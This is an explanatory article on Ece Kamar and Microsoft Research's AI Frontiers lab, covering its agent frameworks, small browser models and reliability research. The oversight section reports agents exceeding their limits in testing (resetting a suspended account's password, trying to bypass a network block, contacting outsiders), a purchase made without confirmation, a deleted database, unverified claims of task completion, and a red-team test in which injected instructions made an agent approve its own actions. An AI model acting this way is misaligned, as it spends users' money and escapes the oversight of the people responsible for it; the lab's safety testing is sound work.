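# Ece Kamar and Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab

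## How the lab was founded and how its mission changed

AI Frontiers was a lab of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research (MSR). It began in October 2023, and the computer scientist Ece Kamar led it. Its researchers built AI agents, which take actions to complete tasks instead of only answering questions, and small language models, which are cheap to run. They also studied where such systems fail. Microsoft moved the lab into another division, Microsoft AI (MAI), in September 2026, and two months later one of the lab's organisers declared that it had ended.

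### Kamar before AI Frontiers

Kamar earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2010 under the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, studying how people and software agents can work as a team. Her thesis, *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*, was partly about when an agent should help a teammate whose plans it doesn't know for certain. In her method, the agent estimates which plans are probable, then weighs the benefits of helping against the drawbacks. At MSR she turned to the reliability of AI. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, she described her work on "blind spots", the errors a system makes because its training data left out part of the world, as when face recognition fails on dark-skinned people. Before AI Frontiers was founded, she was a deputy director of MSR's lab in Redmond, Washington. A Microsoft profile from that time also lists her as technical adviser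 to Aether, the company's internal committee on AI and ethics.

In 2018 Kamar thought that general artificial intelligence was very far off, because AI techniques worked on one narrow area at a time. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, changed her sense of the pace. Her team tested it for Microsoft in the months before its release, and she talked about the experience in April 2023 on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast. (The podcast is not the lab. Microsoft Research's *ai frontiers* episode list runs to September 2023, the month before the lab began.)

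GPT-4's breadth surprised her most. It wrote code, helped with academic papers and produced a poem in Turkish about sunset in Cappadocia. A user who disliked an answer could explain why in ordinary language and get a better one. She also thought that GPT-4 did more than repeat patterns from the internet, since it could combine information and reason over several steps towards a goal, although it was "not a planner yet".

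She was just as specific about GPT-4's failures. It made up facts, lacked fresh information, and could not separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. It was poor at identifying gaps in its knowledge and might try to convince the user that a wrong answer was right, a risk her colleagues called manipulation. Products based on such models also did not learn from the people who used them. She said a colleague who hears "next time, don't do that" can change, but GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, did not yet learn from such feedback.

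To address these faults, Kamar distinguished between a model and a system. A model only turns inputs into outputs, while a system has a purpose and includes the model plus whatever else that purpose requires. For a search engine, this meant giving GPT-4 the top search results before it wrote an answer, and instructing it to cite a source for each fact so that the reader could check. She presented these as short-term measures that reduced the problem without removing it.

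Her assessment of what AI could do quickly became outdated. In May 2025 she said on the From Startup to Exit podcast *Building Responsible AI for the New Era* that she had built an application in an afternoon with the latest coding agents, without writing any code. Her view of the human role changed much less. In 2023 she wanted the person "in the driver's seat", and in 2025 she still could not imagine agents working without human oversight until people understood them far better.

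### A different kind of lab

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who worked in the lab's New York group, gives the fullest account of why it was founded. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that after the release of ChatGPT he saw that research needed more organisation than was typical at MSR. Other groups were putting so much support behind their ideas that one person with a clever idea would probably arrive late and with unconvincing results. Researchers show that a new method works by comparing it with a baseline, which is a good version of existing methods. Beating a weak baseline proves little, and one person could no longer build strong ones.

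According to Langford's post, the lab kept a shared code repository, open by default to all of MSR, with working code for training small models from scratch. Such a pipeline takes substantial effort to build, and Langford knew of at least three other attempts at the company, none of them in a repository visible to all of MSR.

He wrote this after leaving and was unhappy with how the lab had ended, so his account should be read with some caution. But it fits well with what Kamar and her colleagues said in early 2024. In Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), recorded that January, Kamar called AI Frontiers a "mission-focused AI lab" and said that its purpose was not to explore independent research directions. Sébastien Bubeck, who worked on small models, said that planning ten years ahead was meaningless. Ahmed Awadallah, a research manager in the lab, said that findings which once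 took two to five years to reach products now sometimes took weeks or months. Rafah Hosn, who ran the lab's program management, said on Microsoft Research's *Ideas* podcast that a team that spent three months on a pilot would find that four other innovations had overtaken it.

"Mission-focused" meant that the lab had one common aim, which its projects had to serve. Kamar wanted the lab to keep asking whether it was working on the most important problems, and to end research directions as well as start them. This was a change from how she had worked before. In an earlier interview with Halmi, in *Role Models in AI*, she said she had "complete freedom" to choose what to research in her group at Microsoft. Kamar did not think all of MSR should give up that freedom. She said the "traditional MSR labs" could make riskier bets that her own lab might not be able to make, and that she hoped to benefit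 from them.

The lab was also "non-geographical", according to Kamar's Microsoft Research biography. MSR usually organises its labs by place. On one MSR staff list, for example, Susan Dumais is managing director of New England, New York City and Montreal, while Kamar is lab director of AI Frontiers. People in different cities who worked towards the same aim could therefore belong to the same lab.

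The lab's focus seems to have been looser in practice than Kamar's description suggests. Much of the staff worked on agents, while several people in New York, including Langford, were more interested in new ways of training models. Langford places the lab "mostly somewhere in the messy middle" between top-down and bottom-up. Disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve, and the lab was often short of computing power.

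The sources indicate that Kamar led the lab from its early months, but they don't establish that she was its sole founder. The lab's web page lists her as director, and Hosn speaks of working "under Ece Kamar's leadership". Langford writes that "several other folks" shared his view and that they organised to create the lab, but he does not name them. When the host of the January 2024 panel mentioned her new leadership role, Kamar replied that she shared it with Bubeck and Awadallah. Bubeck's title that day was already in Microsoft's generative AI group, and GeekWire later reported that he was leaving for OpenAI.

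### The first mission: a pyramid of models and agents

In January 2024 Kamar said the lab's mission was "expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities" and described its work as a pyramid. General-purpose models, including the lab's Phi family of small language models, formed the base. The next layer was specialisation, or further training to make a model better at a particular skill or subject. Above that was orchestration, in which software such as the lab's AutoGen framework divides a hard task into parts and gives them to different agents.

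At every level of the pyramid, she also wanted systems to learn from use, since even the best ones at the time were "static" and got no better from talking to millions of people. She wanted evaluation at every level too, and compared it to headlights because a lab moving fast needs to see where it is going.

A small language model has few enough parameters to run cheaply, sometimes on a personal device. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Phi-2, the newest Phi model at the time of the panel, had 2.7 billion, and a later model in the family had 14 billion. There is no agreed cut-off for "small". On the panel, Bubeck asked whether 1 billion or 10 billion parameters was large, and treated this as a research question about how much of GPT-4's ability depended on its size. In the lab's work, "small" covers models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

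An AI agent pursues a task by taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action. If someone wants a train ticket, a chatbot can explain how to buy one, then waits for the next message. An agent opens the booking site, finds that the first train is full, picks another and continues until it has the ticket or gets stuck.

Kamar's definition of an agent changed over time. On the Microsoft Research podcast in 2023, she said that an agent should be aware, act and learn, and that her team was building agents to be partners for people, not to act independently in the world. In a 2025 interview with From Startup to Exit, she treated autonomy as the main difference between an agent and a chatbot, and no longer included learning in the definition. She still wanted people to supervise agents, but she now expected agents to do much more between human decisions.

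### From a Pareto frontier to an "agent-native" world

By late 2024 the lab's web page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, gave a more technical mission, to "expand the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". It listed three areas of work: foundation models (the general-purpose models at the base of Kamar's pyramid), "next generation platform capabilities", and evaluation and understanding. The third area had its own programme of new benchmarks and measures.

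A Pareto frontier is the set of systems for which improving one measure means worsening another. In an example with invented numbers, four agents each face 100 ordinary tasks and 100 situations where they might act unsafely.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Unsafe actions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 90 |
| D | 65 | 70 |

D is not on the frontier, because B beats it on both measures. A, B and C are all on it, since each is better than the others at something. Suppose the lab builds agent E, which completes 60 tasks and avoids 97 unsafe actions. E is as capable as C and safer, so the frontier expands. The frontier also expands if the lab builds agent F, which completes 95 tasks and avoids only 30 unsafe actions. No other agent completes as many tasks, so F is on the frontier even though it is the least safe.

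The mission therefore rules out being satisfied with another D, but it does not determine whether the lab should build E or F. Choosing between them requires deciding how much safety a gain in capability is worth, which is not specified in the mission statement. With efficiency as a third measure, there are even more ways to expand the frontier without improving safety.

Kamar's biography gives nearly the same list, "capability, efficiency and control", but without safety. The biography is undated, so it is hard to tell whether one word replaced the other. The two words mean different things. On the 2024 panel, Kamar said specialised models would give her more "control" over what they generate. In that sense, control is the ability to get a model to do what its developer or user wants. Safety is about avoiding harm, including harm that the user asks for, so a model that follows every instruction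 exactly could still be dangerous. The lab may have used the two words loosely for the same work, and this difference alone doesn't show that its policy changed.

The later change is much clearer. In a version of the lab's page last revised in July 2026, Microsoft Research (2024) says that generative AI will only fulfil its promise when people look at the world through an "agent-native lens", which means imagining work and personal life with agents in them from the start instead of adding agents to existing processes. The research areas had changed accordingly. "Adaptive agents" would run for a long time and learn across tasks, "agentic robustness" was about dependable performance, and "agentic ecosystems" was about autonomous agents working with people.

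Models and evaluation no longer had their own research areas. The words "efficiency", "safety" and "control" were gone from the mission and the research areas, and the nearest replacement was "trustworthy performance". These changes don't show that the lab had stopped working on safety or evaluation. The same page lists a 2026 paper on finding the point at which web agents go wrong, and when Microsoft Research announced the move to Microsoft AI that September, it named safety research among the lab's achievements. But the earlier mission had included safety alongside capability as something to improve, while the new one described a future full of agents and defined the lab's job as making them work.

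It split that job into closing two gaps. The capability gap is the distance between what people want agents to do and what agents can do at all. The reliability gap is the distance between what an agent can do sometimes and what it does dependably in real conditions. If an agent books the right train in six attempts out of ten, it has the capability, but few people would trust it with their money. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but showing that it is reliable takes many attempts, including ones where the website has changed, the instructions are vague or someone is trying to trick it.

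## Agents and small models: what the lab built

The lab's two main ideas for closing the capability gap were orchestration and specialisation, the upper layers of Kamar's pyramid. They complement each other because an agent that only has to browse the web may not need a large model.

### How orchestration works

With AutoGen, a developer gives each agent a role and some tools, and the agents work on a task by sending each other messages. In a December 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*, Kamar said that an orchestrator usually divides the problem into steps, delegates each step to the agent with the right abilities, and combines the results.

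Qingyun Wu and colleagues published *AutoGen* in August 2023, two months before AI Frontiers began. Wu's funding came from Penn State University, and they thanked Kamar, Langford and Hosn for discussions and feedback. The lab seems to have inherited a project that some of its people had already helped with, although Tech Brew credited Kamar's lab with developing AutoGen.

In 2024 the lab built Magentic-One, a fuller version of the same idea, on top of AutoGen. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which Kamar co-wrote, gives the example of a user who wants a survey and a short slide presentation of the AI safety papers published in the last month.

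The orchestrator first writes a "task ledger" that lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its educated guesses. Keeping the guesses separate lets the team fall back on them if it gets stuck, without treating them as facts. The orchestrator then reads a description of each agent and writes a plan to search for abstracts, download the relevant papers, summarise them and make the slides.

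It then delegates the steps one at a time. It might have WebSurfer, which controls a browser, find and download the papers, then have FileSurfer open them and extract the main points. Coder writes a program that produces the slides, and ComputerTerminal runs the program and reports any errors. Fourney and colleagues compare the orchestrator's work with WebSurfer to telephone technical support, because the orchestrator has the plan but can't operate the web page itself, so it sends instructions and waits for a report of the result.

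The orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, then decides which agent should act next and what that agent should do. Whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. Once the counter goes above two, it reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents clear their working memory before they start again. If one site keeps blocking WebSurfer, for example, the new plan might be to look for the papers somewhere else.

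The researchers tested Magentic-One on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. GAIA has questions that require web browsing, files and code; AssistantBench has time-consuming questions about real websites; and WebArena has tasks on imitation websites.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Magentic-One | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6.7% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench | 16.5% | 27.7% | 26.4% | not given |
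| WebArena | 14.9% | 32.8% | 57.1% | 78.2% |

These scores are now out of date, but they were competitive at the time. On GAIA and AssistantBench, the differences between Magentic-One and the best other systems were not statistically significant. On WebArena, two systems were clearly better. Magentic-One's WebArena score may also be slightly inflated, since it completed 35.1% of the tasks that the researchers had used for debugging and 30.5% of the rest.

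A good part of Magentic-One's performance came from planning and checking progress. When the researchers swapped the orchestrator for a simpler one from AutoGen, which only chose the next agent to speak, performance on a set of GAIA questions fell by 31%. Removing any one kind of worker reduced performance by 21% to 39%. Magentic-One compared better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that the added complexity helps with long tasks but creates more chances for error on short ones.

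### What better models did to orchestration

In December 2024 Kamar told Tech Brew that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, could do by default some of the reasoning that had previously required several agents. But she did not expect teams of agents to disappear, because organisations were creating lasting agents to represent different kinds of expertise, and something would have to coordinate them. She wondered whether marketplaces of such agents would follow.

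The lab's later work supports the first part of her prediction. In 2025, the lab's researchers used a team of agents based on Magentic-One and its successor, Magentic-UI, to produce training data for a browser agent. The agents completed 67% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites. For the next version, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues replaced the team with a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the success rate rose to 83% (*Fara-1.5*, 2026).

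The model and the number of agents both changed, so this doesn't show that one agent beats several when they use the same model. But one reason for the switch was that a single agent improves with each new model, without anyone having to redesign the orchestration. In 2024 Fourney and colleagues had called the multi-agent approach "poised to become the leading paradigm", but within two years the lab had switched to a single agent for this job.

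It is harder to tell whether Kamar was right about lasting expert agents. Microsoft still builds software for coordinating agents, but according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, AutoGen is now in "maintenance mode", getting bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, also replaces Semantic Kernel, another of the company's toolkits. Microsoft says the same teams built the new framework, and intends it for finished products. This suggests that the company expects customers to want several agents working together, but it doesn't show that those customers have built the kind of agents Kamar had in mind.

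### The case for small models

Kamar argues for specialisation because different agents need different abilities. An agent that uses the web has little in common with one that helps doctors with medical questions. If the same model powers both, she told Tech Brew, it needs to "know everything", so it has to be very large. A developer who knows exactly what an agent must do can train a small model for those abilities alone, which is much cheaper.

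The argument is weakest at the word "exactly", because it works only if someone can list what a job requires before training the model, and some jobs are broader than they sound.

The lab's later work built on two earlier projects. One was Phi, a family of small, general models whose developers relied heavily on carefully selected text and synthetic data to make up for the models' fewer parameters. Microsoft Research includes Phi among the things the lab "shipped", but the lab was not solely responsible for it. The first Phi model came out in June 2023, before the lab existed, and Bubeck, one of the main researchers behind the family, was soon in another Microsoft group.

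AgentInstruct dates from 2024, when the lab already existed. According to Microsoft Research's *News & features*, it is a team of agents that turns raw source material into training examples for other models. The lab was therefore orchestrating agents to make better models as well as to complete tasks for users.

### Fara: a small model for the browser

The lab's computer-use models are a good test of Kamar's argument because each has a single job, operating a web browser. Kamar was not an author of the Fara papers, but her colleagues thanked her in *Fara-7B* (2025) and its successor.

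Fara-7B, which the lab released in November 2025, has 7 billion parameters. Training such a model requires step-by-step records of tasks on websites. Paying people to produce these records is slow and expensive, so the lab used synthetic data. A language model invented plausible tasks for real websites, the team of agents based on Magentic-One attempted them, and AI judges discarded the failed attempts. Each successful run cost about a dollar. The lab then trained Fara-7B to imitate the successful runs one step at a time.

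Fara1.5 followed in May 2026, with versions of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It looks at screenshots of the browser, writes a short thought, takes one action such as a click, and looks again. Awadallah and colleagues made three main changes to the training:

- GPT-5.4 replaced the team of agents as the teacher. The researchers stopped it from using some shortcuts, such as writing complicated web addresses, that a small model would struggle to copy.
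- They built six imitation applications, including an email client and a calendar. The teacher could send messages there without bothering anyone, and the researchers could check the application's database to see whether an action had worked.
- A run now had to pass three separate checks. It had to be correct, avoid wasted steps, and consult the user before actions such as an unapproved purchase.

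Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, in *Fara1.5*, Microsoft's page about the models, give these results on two benchmarks that use live websites:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5, 8 billion (Alibaba) | 78.1% | 48.6% |
| Fara1.5, 4 billion | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5, 27 billion | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | not given | 57.3% |
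| Operator (OpenAI) | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Navigator n1 (Yutori) | not given | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% |

Microsoft Research's launch announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026), put the largest model above 90% on Online-Mind2Web, and Microsoft's *Fara1.5* product page repeats the number. The 72.3% in the table is almost certainly the correct figure, because it matches the technical paper and a score of 90% would put the model well ahead of its teacher.

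Even with the lower figure, the results support Kamar's argument. The 9-billion-parameter model beat Operator on Online-Mind2Web and came close to it on WebVoyager. But Operator and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were 2025 systems, and GPT-5.4 is a more demanding comparison. The lab also took the Operator and Gemini scores from developers or a public leaderboard rather than running new tests.

The 9-billion-parameter model fell further behind GPT-5.4 as the tasks became less ordinary. It trailed by 7 points on WebVoyager and 20 on Online-Mind2Web. On WebTailBench, the lab's own set of less common web tasks, it reached the correct final result 32.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for GPT-5.4. Extra parameters also helped within the Fara family, even for a single job. With identical training data, the 27-billion model beat the 4-billion one by 15 points on Online-Mind2Web.

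Small models cost less to run than large ones, and anyone can download Fara1.5 and use it for free. Training the 9-billion-parameter version took about four days on 32 high-end chips. It was inexpensive partly because other companies had already paid to develop the general models the lab used. The lab started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and produced the training examples with GPT-5.4.

### MagenticLite: small models in a team

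The lab combined its two ideas in MagenticLite, an experimental application that works with a user's browser and files. A 14-billion-parameter model called MagenticBrain acts as the orchestrator, and Fara1.5 handles the browser. If a user wants a dentist appointment on Tuesday afternoon and an entry in the calendar, MagenticBrain breaks the request into steps, hands the booking to Fara1.5, and moves on to the calendar entry once it has the result.

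In the standard version of Magentic-One, the same large model, GPT-4o, filled almost every role under different instructions. In MagenticLite, each role has a small model that the lab trained for it. Using a small model as the orchestrator was unusual, because planning and coordination require the most reasoning and developers normally use their strongest model for them. Microsoft Research trained MagenticBrain, the orchestrator model, inside the application, with examples of when to write code, when to use a tool and when to hand the work to Fara1.5.

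Orchestration also has a new purpose with small models, which get worse faster than large ones as they have to keep track of more text. MagenticLite therefore plans a little at a time, summarises earlier steps and gives each model a narrow part of the task. Small models still benefit from working in a team, even though a model like GPT-5.4 may no longer need one for browser tasks.

There is less evidence for MagenticBrain than for Fara1.5. Microsoft Research gave no benchmark score for MagenticBrain or for the complete application, so the announcement doesn't show how much capability is lost by using a small orchestrator.

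### Echoverse and the limits of specialisation

In July 2026 the lab published Echoverse, a project Kamar co-authored that tests specialisation more directly. The researchers built imitations of ten kinds of application, including banking, email, health records and code hosting. They added two sets of practice pages, one for date pickers (small calendars for choosing a date) and one for search filters. GPT-5.4 attempted tasks in all twelve, and the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on its successful attempts.

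The researchers then ran fourteen tests, one for each application and two each for date pickers and filters, to compare familiar designs with new ones. The scores below come from the technical report *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fourteen | 36.5% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| Email | 64.2% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
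| Date pickers, familiar designs | 60.0% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Date pickers, new designs | 34.0% | 52.0% | 94.7% |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 66.5% | 71.5% | not given |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 40.5% | 43.4% | not given |

Training added about 31 points on the fourteen tests in imitation applications, but only 5 and 3 points on the live-web benchmarks. Those live-web runs used a browser service that avoids blocks on automated visitors. Without the service, the gains were 5 and 8 points.

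*Echoverse*, the Microsoft Research post that presented the work, attributes the difference to coverage. The imitation applications mostly involve logging in and changing something, such as sending a message or making a payment, while the live benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites. A smaller experiment fits this explanation: adding the imitation code-hosting site to the training data raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%.

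The explanation is convincing, but it also shows a limit of Kamar's argument. Using the web involves many different tasks, and a small model that learns some of them gets only modestly better at the others. The problem is clearest with date pickers, where the small model was almost level with GPT-5.4 on familiar designs but 43 points behind on new ones. With filters, however, the small model scored 84.1% on new designs, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.4. So a small model can learn a skill that carries over to new situations, but a developer can't assume that it will.

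More examples of the same kind did not solve this. When the researchers went from 6,400 to 20,000 training runs in the same applications, the WebVoyager score barely moved and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more kinds of application did help, so a good specialist for the web needs fairly broad training.

The quality of the imitation applications also affected the results. In the lodging application, a faulty guest-count control had made some bookings impossible. After the researchers fixed such faults, a model trained on the improved version scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%, although the set of tasks had also changed. In another experiment, training on a simplistic imitation of a recipe site lowered the score on the real site from 80% to 75%, while training on a more realistic one raised it to 85%. Pandya and colleagues caution that this comparison used only a few dozen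 tasks per site.

Specialisation worked best where the researchers could define the task and train the model on it directly. After training, the small model beat GPT-5.4 in the email and banking applications, so a company that wants an agent for one internal system might reasonably choose it. GPT-5.4's breadth was still a large advantage for an agent that has to work on any website.

A small model trained only to copy successful runs also gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers therefore trained their model further in five of the applications using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Its score on 125 new tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. They measured that gain only inside the imitation applications, so it is unclear how much of it would carry over to real websites.

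## Measuring agents' failures and keeping people in charge

In December 2024 Kamar told Tech Brew that two main things were holding agents back. They could not yet do many of the tasks people wanted, and people could not be sure that agents would act safely. She said the best systems the lab was building could reliably do "30% to 35%" of its test tasks, compared with around 85% for a person.

She did not name the test, but the numbers probably came from Magentic-One, which the lab had published the month before. Running on GPT-4o alone, Magentic-One completed about 32% of the tasks in GAIA and 33% of those in WebArena. Human scores on the two benchmarks average 85.1%. If so, "reliably" was too strong, because these scores count completed tasks and don't measure whether a system could complete the same task again.

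Kamar's figures are now out of date. By July 2025 the top system on GAIA's public leaderboard scored 80%, according to *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5.4 also did well on a different benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, scoring 83% in the lab's tests for Fara1.5. On tests of this kind, agents have closed most of the capability gap she described. There has been much less progress on the reliability gap.

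### Why one success is not enough

Kamar gave the example of an agent that buys tickets. She wanted to be sure it would buy the right one before she handed over the job. Buying the right ticket reliably is hard because a booking has many steps and one mistake can ruin it.

If a booking takes ten steps, from reading the date to entering the passenger's name, and the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 74% chance of getting all ten right (0.97^10). Roughly one booking in four goes wrong. With twenty steps, the chance of success falls to 54%. To get ten-step bookings right 95% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99.5% reliable at each step.

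This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never notices and fixes one. Real agents sometimes recover, so they may do better. The calculation also treats all failures as equal, as most benchmarks do, but buying the wrong ticket costs the user money, whereas giving up only wastes their time. Kamar treated wrong purchases as a safety problem, separate from whether agents could complete enough tasks.

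The lab had already found a related problem in the models that power agents, some of which answered the same question differently when asked again. For the *Eureka* evaluation framework, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024; Kamar was not an author) tested 12 leading models on benchmarks that were still hard for many of them. They broke the results down by type of question, since one average can hide a serious weakness. They also gave models identical questions three times with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro's three runs disagreed on 26% of a sample of questions combining text and images. Its scores within each subject area moved by only a few points, so the scores alone would have hidden most of the instability. Some other models, including two from the Llama family, gave almost the same answers every time.

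Balachandran and colleagues also compared new versions of models with old ones. In several cases, more than 10% of results got worse after an update, even where the new version was better overall. For someone who relies on an agent, this means an upgrade can break a task that used to work.

### Measuring reliability separately

Eureka tested models answering questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), tested agents and measured their reliability separately from task success. The agents used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

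Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

| Dimension | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Good with tool failures, but many models are still sensitive to rewording |
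| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Average confidence is more accurate, but on GAIA agents have not become better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Recent models break far fewer, but wrong charges and refunds remain common |

The researchers measure how consistent an agent's results are by taking the share of attempts that succeed on each task, *p*, calculating (2*p* − 1)², and averaging this over all tasks. With five attempts at a task, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

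The measure distinguishes between agents that would get the same ordinary score. For example, two agents might each complete half of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same half, so its owner can learn which jobs to give it. The other has an even chance on every task, so its owner can't predict which tasks it will complete. The first scores 1 for consistency, while the second's score gets closer to 0 the more times the researchers repeat the test.

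Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This supports the lab's decision to treat capability and reliability as separate gaps. However, Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, so other agents might do better.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is mildly encouraging for the lab's work on small models, but an agent that fails the same tasks every time also scores high on consistency.

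### Kamar's argument for human oversight

Kamar's answer to unreliable agents was to keep people in charge of them. Her argument in the Tech Brew interview has three premises:

- Agents take actions with real consequences, such as spending someone's money.
- They are not close to perfect.
- People can correct them only if they understand what the agents are doing.

She concluded that human control is "paramount" and "cannot be overridden by AI agents" unless they reach a much higher level of maturity.

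The tests of Magentic-One give good evidence that agents' actions can have unwanted consequences. After a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. Some recognised that a site was an imitation of Reddit and tried to reach the real one, but a network block stopped them. They also accepted websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone.

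In a handful of cases, the agents tried to get help from people outside the test. They attempted to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them. Fourney and colleagues don't say how often agents took risky steps overall, so their examples show only that such steps can happen. They advised giving agents as little access as possible and making them pause for human input before doing anything costly or irreversible.

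Ordinary users have run into similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite being told not to.

The premise that agents are far from perfect was plainly true in 2024. It is less true now of their ability to complete benchmark tasks, but the Princeton results suggest that they are still far from completing them reliably.

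Kamar told Microsoft's WorkLab newsletter that people need "informed trust" in agents, which means knowing enough to see that things are going well and being able to step in. For example, if an agent plans to find information, write an email and query a database, the user might ask to do the database step together, name a different database, or tell the agent to stop.

### How much can people supervise?

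The lab built Magentic-UI, an experimental application based on Magentic-One, to make this kind of supervision practical. Kamar co-wrote the paper about the application, in which the user works as a member of the agents' team. The agents propose a plan, which the user can edit, and start work only once the user accepts it. The user can interrupt at any time and take over the browser, and the agents can ask for help when they are stuck.

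To decide when an action needs approval, Magentic-UI uses labels that its developers gave to each type of action. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling never is and goes ahead without approval. For actions that are only sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask the user.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a little help from a user lets Magentic-UI complete more tasks, using 162 GAIA tasks and a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks without a user, 42.6% with a simulated user running on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that ran on the same model as the agents but had notes on how to solve each task. With the notes-equipped user, it asked for help during only 10% of tasks. But that user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part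 of the gain came from replacing the agents' work rather than correcting it. A real person might also be slower or less attentive.

The researchers then watched twelve people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Participants liked editing the plans and wanted to approve important steps such as payments. Half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Some checked the agents' work closely, while others barely looked at it. One noticed that the ticket prices didn't come from the aquarium's official site but decided to trust the answer anyway.

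Kamar's argument faces a serious difficulty. Her conclusion requires people who understand the agent and can correct it, but clicking an approval button doesn't show that someone understood what they approved. If the agent asks too often, people may stop reading the requests, and if it asks too rarely, they may miss the mistake that matters. Agents also can't yet be relied on to say when they need checking. In the logs of Magentic-One, the second most common type of error was declaring a task complete without properly verifying the result.

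The lab's researchers tested Magentic-UI in 24 scenarios with requests or websites designed to make it do something harmful, and none succeeded with its normal protections on. In a development version with the protections off, malicious instructions could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. So when Kamar says that agents cannot override human control, she is describing a requirement that engineers have to enforce from outside the model, because an agent will not necessarily respect it on its own.

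### Memory as a source of trust

In 2023 Kamar noted that AI products did not learn from their users. In the later Tech Brew interview, she said that to be trusted, an agent must remember earlier corrections and act on them, so that people see it working as they expect.

Magentic-One did not keep what it learned after each task, so on WebArena it had to work out the same steps again and again, which Fourney and colleagues called "exhausting and frustrating to watch". Magentic-UI can turn a completed task into a saved plan that the user can edit and reuse, but it does not store personal preferences. The twelve-person study was too short to test the memory feature, so the lab had no evidence that the feature made people's trust more accurate.

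Memory could make an agent more reliable at repeated tasks, and it would save people from repeating corrections. But a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. The agent in the ticket example, which gets 74% of bookings right, would get five in a row right about 22% of the time. A user who saw those five successes might reasonably stop checking, and would then have about a one in four chance of getting a wrong ticket on the next trip. An agent that learns also keeps changing, so its past record may become less useful for predicting what it will do next.

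### Agents that deal with other agents

The examples so far involve one person supervising one agent or team of agents. In 2024 Kamar said that marketplaces of agents would also raise questions about how agents check each other's claims and share information. The lab later studied these questions in simulated markets.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave each customer an agent that could search for businesses, talk to their agents and pay. They thanked Kamar for feedback, but she was not an author. The larger market had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which sold Mexican food or building work. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

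They measured a customer's benefit as the value of having the whole request met, minus the price paid. They set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the average is $10, a $9 meal that meets every requirement gives a benefit of $11. An $8 meal without the outdoor seating the customer wanted gives a loss of $8, because a partly met request counts as having no value.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with ordinary search. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

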